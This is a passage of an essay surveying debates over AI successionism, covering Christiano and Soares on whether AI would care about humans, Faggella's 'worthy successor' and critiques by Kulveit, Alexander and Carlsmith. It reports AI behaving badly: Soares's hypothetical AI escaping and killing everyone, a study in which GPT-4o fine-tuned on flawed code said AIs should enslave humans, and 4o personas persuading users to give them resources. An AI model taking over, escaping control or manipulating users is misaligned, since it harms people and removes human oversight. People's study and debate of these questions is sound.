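Soares's high opinion of aliens depends on a judgment that Yudkowsky might not share. Soares guesses that the most common aliens are unconscious "brethren", which have complex cultures and interesting minds but feel nothing, and thinks humans might on reflection value a universe full of them. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a universe without consciousness might as well not exist would have to move much of the aliens' 43% from Pretty Good to Unconscious Meh.

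The ranking also reverses for someone who mainly wants to avoid a future worse than nothing. The chance of a Weak Dystopia is 5% with aliens and less than 0.5% with misaligned AI. Conscious aliens are more likely to care about conscious experience, which they could make terrible as well as wonderful, while an AI that makes squiggles has no reason to do either.

### Would an AI care about us a little?

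In 2023, Soares argued, as Yudkowsky had, that AIs will not want to welcome strange minds unless people manage to build that wish in. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the suggestion that a powerful AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms, though he did not dispute that the wish to welcome strange minds might have to be built in.

Christiano pointed out that humans care slightly about weaker creatures, including what those creatures want. He thought humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources on this. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and Christiano asked what justified such a large gap when the only intelligent species we know of does care.

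Yudkowsky had explained human kindness as the result of many accidents of our history, such as our need to trade favors and our use of empathy to predict each other. Christiano thought this made kindness in other minds more likely, not less, because if many separate causes can each produce some kindness, other minds will probably have a few causes of their own. Developers train AIs to imitate people and to act kindly, which could be one such cause. He granted that training could eventually remove kindness from an AI if being kind kept lowering its score.

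Soares doubted that humans care in quite the way Christiano described. If we met a young alien species, he said, we would probably teach it the meaning of friendship rather than just give it what it wanted. He added that an AI could "satisfy" people's preferences in many ways that would ruin them, for example by granting foolish wishes before anyone was wise enough to use them. Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes respect for other people's choices, so someone who sees that the people they are trying to help hate the help will try something else.

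The exchange led Soares to take somewhat more seriously the chance that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but warp them, and he thought Christiano's argument might support at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of this. Another participant asked why an AI with a trace of kindness might not also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano agreed that it might, since he was arguing only against complete indifference. He still thought that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and that the world should try hard to avoid one.

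Keeping today's people alive is different from creating a valuable future. An AI that spent a billionth of its resources on humans might leave them the Earth and turn everything else into squiggles. That would matter enormously to the survivors, but the future would still have lost almost all of its potential value. Conversely, an AI could kill everyone and then build a flourishing civilization.

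Christiano summarized a view about the wider future that he thought Soares had failed to address. On this view, the paperclip example is persuasive only because paperclips are sterile and boring, but it is unrealistic to expect AIs to want something like that. They might instead have strange and varied desires, produced by selection as ours were. Humans should then give some weight to the fact that the positions could have been reversed. Soares accepted this as a fair summary but not as a reason to expect good results, since he thinks varied desires can still leave out everything worthwhile.

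### Do AIs learn values from human text?

Today's language models are first trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people's hopes and moral judgments. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this had weakened an older reason for concern. Earlier writers had expected it to be very hard to give a computer a usable measure of how good an outcome is by human standards. GPT-4 could already judge many ordinary situations much as a person would, and developers could in principle use its judgments as that measure.

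Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care. A con artist, for example, can know what a victim wants without wanting the victim to have it. This reply answers the claim that GPT-4's good judgment proves it has good motives, but not Barnett's narrower point, because a reliable measure of human values would still be useful for training other systems.

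A LessWrong writer made a bolder case in 2025. Models trained on data about the same world tend to form similar internal concepts, so the writer expected AI successors to be much less alien than Yudkowsky had feared. The writer guessed the chances that they would be conscious, exist as more than one mind, care about each other, get bored, avoid cheating their own reward systems and keep learning. Multiplying the guesses gives

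0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46,

which the writer lowered to about a third to allow for anything missing from the list. The chance that all six traits would be absent came out at only 4 in 10 million, and the writer took this as a rough estimate for the classic paperclip future.

If values are fragile, so that losing any one trait is enough to ruin the future, the figure that matters is the 54% chance of ruin implied by the writer's own guesses, not that second figure. Multiplying the guesses also assumes the traits are independent, and a commenter noted that an AI could have all six and still want paperclips.

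Similar concepts do not guarantee similar characters either. An OpenAI employee has said that repeating the same training with a different random seed can give a model a slightly different personality. Jan Betley and colleagues found a much larger change in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. About 20% of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to code were then hostile or harmful, and it sometimes said AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

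This suggests the model had learned from human writing that different kinds of malice tend to occur together, which supports the idea that such models absorb human moral concepts. But a small amount of further training made it act on the wrong ones.

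## Faggella's worthy successor and the case for human control

Daniel Faggella thinks AI should eventually take over the future, but only an AI that deserves to, and he doubts that today's race between companies will produce one. Like Yudkowsky, he would not want a universe of paperclips. The two differ mainly over what would make an AI deserving.

### What makes a successor worthy

Faggella says a worthy successor must be conscious and must keep developing new abilities and new kinds of experience. He calls the second trait autopoiesis, a term biologists use for the way living things continually produce and maintain themselves. He borrows the word *potentia* from the philosopher Spinoza for the whole range of powers that living things use to survive and act. That range has grown enormously since life began. Faggella thinks most of what is valuable in the universe is still undiscovered, and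 that a worthy successor would go on discovering it.

This is why he objects to what he calls an "eternal hominid kingdom", in which humans or something like them stay in charge forever. He thinks it is unrealistic and would also be a poor ending. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), quotes him describing an AI "that is above man as man is above rodents." Few people wish that rodents had remained the most intelligent animals on Earth, so on this view they should not wish for humans to remain so either. But people are judging the rise of humans by human values. A rat judging by its own interests might well disagree, since humans trap and poison rats.

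Faggella does not say that any powerful AI would be a worthy successor. He has called the current AI race reckless and says that, if anything, he favors slowing AI down so that people can make sure it is going in the right direction. In January 2026, he and the writer Robert Wright discussed succession scenarios to avoid, as well as the traits of a worthy successor, for Wright's *AI After Us* (2026).

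In January 2025 Faggella interviewed Yudkowsky for *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an episode of his series on governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can. Yudkowsky also hopes for augmentation. He has said elsewhere that a few years' pause would not be enough to align AI, and that he would rather people use the time to make humans smarter. Both men want minds beyond today's humans, and neither wants companies to rush. Yudkowsky wants smarter people so that human values have a better chance of shaping what follows. Faggella sees a merger of humans and machines as one of the ways life will expand beyond humanity, and human values as only one stage in that expansion.

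### The reply to Page and Sutton

Other successionists require less of humanity's successor. Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, since humans need not be the final form of intelligent life.

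Yudkowsky and Soares answer them in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They share much of the feeling behind these remarks. They say they care about minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, and that it would be a betrayal for humans to create machines that think and feel and then enslave them. They even think humanity should build superintelligence someday.

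They object to killing everyone who gets in the way of a vision of the future, and call it supervillain behavior. They also expect the vision to fail, because a superintelligence might not be conscious, and even a conscious one might not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. Page's contest does not solve this problem, because winning a competition for resources proves only that the winner is good at getting resources.

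Soares tells a story about AI engineers who reassure each other as they add computing power. One doubts that the AI will be obsessed with a single thing. Another replies that humans would look obsessed to a mind that wanted titanium cubes, since we would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilizations and never spare one for cubes. The first then says that the AI's values will at least be complex, which is good news for anyone who values complexity. The AI then escapes, burns everyone on Earth for fuel, takes apart the stars of young alien civilizations, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since the puppets never say the same thing twice, but nobody is watching them, and the AI itself never had feelings.

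This is the point Soares made to Christiano, that varied desires can still leave out everything worthwhile.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a tolerant society can lose its tolerance by putting up with people who want to abolish it. Most possible minds do not value variety. If the first superintelligence is one of them and seizes every resource it can reach, no other civilization will be able to exist there. Yudkowsky and Soares object only to giving such a mind absolute power. They would not ban these minds forever, and think a diverse civilization with good safeguards might one day create a few because they would be interesting.

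### Is it parochial to judge by human values?

A critic can still object that Yudkowsky will accept a civilization, however strange, only if it is good by a standard that came from human brains.

Yudkowsky's answer, as in *Value is Fragile*, is that the critic's standard also comes from human values, and a paperclip maximizer would never accuse anyone of speciesism. Caring about other minds is also no reason to be indifferent to what they want. A person who cares about strangers can still stop one who is about to burn down the street, out of concern for the others who live there.

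Humans can also hold values that are not about humans, such as concern for whales.

This reply works well against Page but less well against Faggella, who already requires consciousness and would reject the puppet shows as firmly as Soares does. Faggella claims that human values may be too limited a standard for judging what minds could become, much as a rodent's values would be for judging music. The fact that he holds this view with a human brain does not show that it is wrong.

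Faggella's own position has a gap, though. An AI could be conscious and endlessly inventive but also miserable, and it could allow no other mind to exist. Such an AI would appear to have both of his traits. He could exclude it by adding joy or kindness to the list, but these are things that people value, and each addition makes his list look more like Yudkowsky's. If he says instead that the highest values are beyond human understanding, then no human can tell a worthy successor from an AI that only seems to be one.

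People also can't tell whether an AI is a worthy successor by asking themselves whether they want it to take over. Kulveit points out that some personas of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, though hardly anyone would want 4o to run the future. A more capable AI could be far more persuasive without being any more worthy. Coherent extrapolated volition has a milder form of this problem, since people would have to trust a machine's account of what they would want if they were wiser. But it at least starts from what they value now.

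### Three kinds of human primacy

People who want humans to stay in control can mean quite different things by it.

| Who keeps control | Could people change radically? | Could AIs take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified humans, forever | No | No |
| Human descendants, however changed | Yes | No |
| Present humans, who decide what comes next | If they choose | If they choose |

Yudkowsky rejects permanent rule by unmodified humans. He and Soares say that a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans sounds "outright dystopian". That is mainly an objection to freezing values, and unmodified humans could still change their values. He also objects that they would miss most of what minds could explore, which applies even if their values changed.

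A LessWrong writer who opposes successionism defends rule by human descendants. The writer simply prefers their own kind, as people prefer their own families, and does not claim that biological humans have some special moral worth, which would be hard to justify. Nobody would sterilize their relatives to make room for kinder and smarter strangers. The writer is happy that chimp-like ancestors gradually became human, because each generation came from the last and none was replaced. The writer also imagines chimps raising llamas for meat. The llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. The writer thinks the chimps would be right to object, however good the llamas were.

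The example also answers a common argument for AI succession, that AIs are our children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and Sutton has said that we should guide AIs as we guide children and then let them grow into their own beings. In the example, the chimps also raised the llamas, but the llamas were still not their descendants.

One commenter replied that a preference being inborn does not justify acting on it, since people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them and work hard to suppress it. Another answered that people suppress that urge because it damages other things they want, while a preference for one's own family usually does not. The first commenter thought a preference for humans would do such damage, since a world with room only for humans would have less joy and variety. The same commenter could imagine loving an artificial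 successor as much as a grandchild, but would want to meet it first.

The writer's view has little to do with biology. The writer would perhaps accept a simulation in which their family lived and evolved at enormous speed before their descendants repopulated the Earth, as long as the simulation had no errors and everyone in the chain lived a full life. The writer would count software descended from people in this way as kin, but not flesh-and-blood llamas.

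Someone else proposed a compromise. People who want ordinary human lives would get everything within a billion light-years, and people with grander plans would get the rest. If the reachable universe extends about 10 billion light-years, as another commenter suggested, the ordinary people would get a tenth of the radius and so a thousandth of the volume, which is still vastly more than they could need. The writer turned the deal down because ordinary people do not want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of somebody else's utopia, and dividing up the galaxies would not remove the danger of getting there.

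*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. If a clever trick could defeat them, Alexander bets that even Page would want humans to use it. He adds that no one would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that the rights to life, liberty and property come before the question of which species is superior.

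These rights protect people from being killed or robbed, but they do not guarantee that humans will have heirs. In the more hopeful of Alexander's two stories about AI, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy and make art we could not understand, while humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because "sexbots were more fun than real relationships." Alexander can accept something close to this if the AIs are conscious, distinct individuals who care about things like art and philosophy. The writer of the llama story would see it as a disaster, even though nobody used force.

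Alexander also doubts that merging with AI would preserve a role for humans. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects the human part of a merged mind to become superfluous in the same way, so a merger may preserve human control only briefly. His argument does not count against Yudkowsky's proposal to make biological humans smarter before anyone builds a superintelligence.

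Yudkowsky is among those who want present humans to decide what comes next, though he would base that decision on what they would want after much more thought. He does not require humanity's heirs to be human or descended from humans. He and Soares write about planting seeds carefully, then stepping back to let them grow in "free, weird, and wild ways."

Kulveit argues that people alive now have no moral right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might live later. A much wiser humanity might decide on some kind of handover, but he thinks people should first find out how wise they can become, individually and together. His argument would rule out an early handover even if a majority voted for it.

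Matthew Barnett and two co-authors, whom Kulveit quotes, deny that people have much to decide. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Kulveit is suspicious of anyone who claims to know where history is heading because, he says, every genocidal ideology has claimed the same.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads because it relieves distress. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, and they also want to see themselves as good. Others are sad that machines may make their talents pointless, or are used to thinking of technology as progress. An ideology in which AI is humanity's rightful heir helps with all of this, because it lets the builders see themselves as heroes and treats what humans lose as destined.

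Kulveit says he is setting aside whether the idea is true, although he believes it is false and dangerous. A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyze opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about how ideas of AI doom spread, and had been collecting notes on them.

An account of why people believe something can still affect how much weight their belief deserves. By Bayes' rule, when an idea becomes popular, the odds that it is true should change by the factor

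*P*(popular if true) / *P*(popular if false).

If successionism would comfort people equally well whether or not it is true, the Bayes factor is 1 and its popularity doesn't change the odds that it is true. Kulveit's account can therefore remove one reason to believe in successionism without supplying a reason to reject it.

He does offer such reasons in an appendix. One is that successionists often argue only that some kind of succession might someday be good, then act as if they had shown that the kind we are likely to get is good. Faggella does not make this mistake, since he insists on the difference between the two claims.

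In May 2026, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* described the movement to a wider public and called for "a new humanism" before the successionists win.

In a later LessWrong essay, the author tries to show what is wrong with the reasoning itself. The author imagines meeting a stranger in a forest who offers a "forestier" one, with plastic plants and drones in place of birds. The stranger promises more of whatever the author likes about real plants. The author argues that people cannot list everything they love about a forest, so a replacement built from any list will lose something. Human happiness and love are even harder to list.

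The author applies this to people who say that complexity is what matters. One standard measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a thing. A random string of digits has no pattern that would make the program shorter, so it scores as high as possible, and a universe that maximized this measure would be noise. The author suspects that the unfamiliar word *potentia* only hides the difficulty.

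A commenter replied that plastic plants are an obviously bad improvement and that the author had not tried to imagine a good one. Loggers have cut down 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, so the forests people love today are already poorer than they were. With better technology, people could grow trees as tall as redwoods, with handholds for climbing and peaches or walnuts to eat, in a forest with fireflies and no ticks. The commenter would gladly replace some forests with this one, but not all.

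The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks no successor could be an improvement. It also helps Yudkowsky, because the better forest is better by the standards of someone who loves forests. A reader of the same essay defended Faggella by saying that *potentia* was never meant as a quantity to maximize. On this reading, Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the future and does not assume that AIs must replace people. If so, the argument about noise does not apply to him, but he then needs to explain which processes are good.

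### Fairness to AIs with different values

Most of these writers ask what would happen to humans, or to the future, if AIs took over. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer), the essay that followed *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what humans would owe to AIs that want different things. He thinks we should try to be a species that aliens would not be afraid to create, which reverses the roles in Alexander's example of the fleet.

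He first separates two worries. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will end up shaping the future and waste it. To consider the second worry on its own, he imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and stack them neatly in the garage. Most people would leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector.

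The group then becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, through honest work and fair trade. It never harms anyone, and other people keep plenty of room for their own lives, but most of the future's resources go to paperclips. Carlsmith would still call this a catastrophic waste, but he denies that it would justify the kind of violence people may use against an invader, because nobody has invaded. The situation is closer to a race between two countries to settle empty land.

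Yudkowsky's warnings usually combine the two worries, since a paperclip maximizer would kill everyone and waste the galaxies. Carlsmith agrees that real misaligned AIs may be nothing like the paperclip lovers he imagines. But if peaceful AIs with odd values appear, "their values differ from ours" would be a poor reason to deny them a say, because it would also exclude many humans.

This leads him to criticize coherent extrapolated volition, which counts the wishes of all living humans and nobody else. Carlsmith thinks it should plausibly also include AIs that are as intelligent as humans and matter morally, if such AIs exist by the time anyone could carry it out. Leaving them out because they are not human really would be speciesism, and Yudkowsky's reasons for including all of humanity, such as fairness and not being a jerk, seem to apply to them too.

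Yudkowsky's defenders can answer, as they do about mammals, that people's extrapolated wishes would protect AIs anyway. But someone could have used the same argument to exclude any group of humans, who would have been right to reject it. Giving AIs votes also poses a practical problem, because software is easy to copy. If every AI had an equal vote, whoever could run the most copies would win.

In 2008, Yudkowsky advised against creating such minds until people were much better prepared to deal with them. Carlsmith agrees, but he fears that people will create them anyway and will need a better plan. He does not offer one, and says only that it should tolerate an AI that makes paperclips in its own backyard, but not one that wants to murder people, keep slaves or run a torture chamber there.
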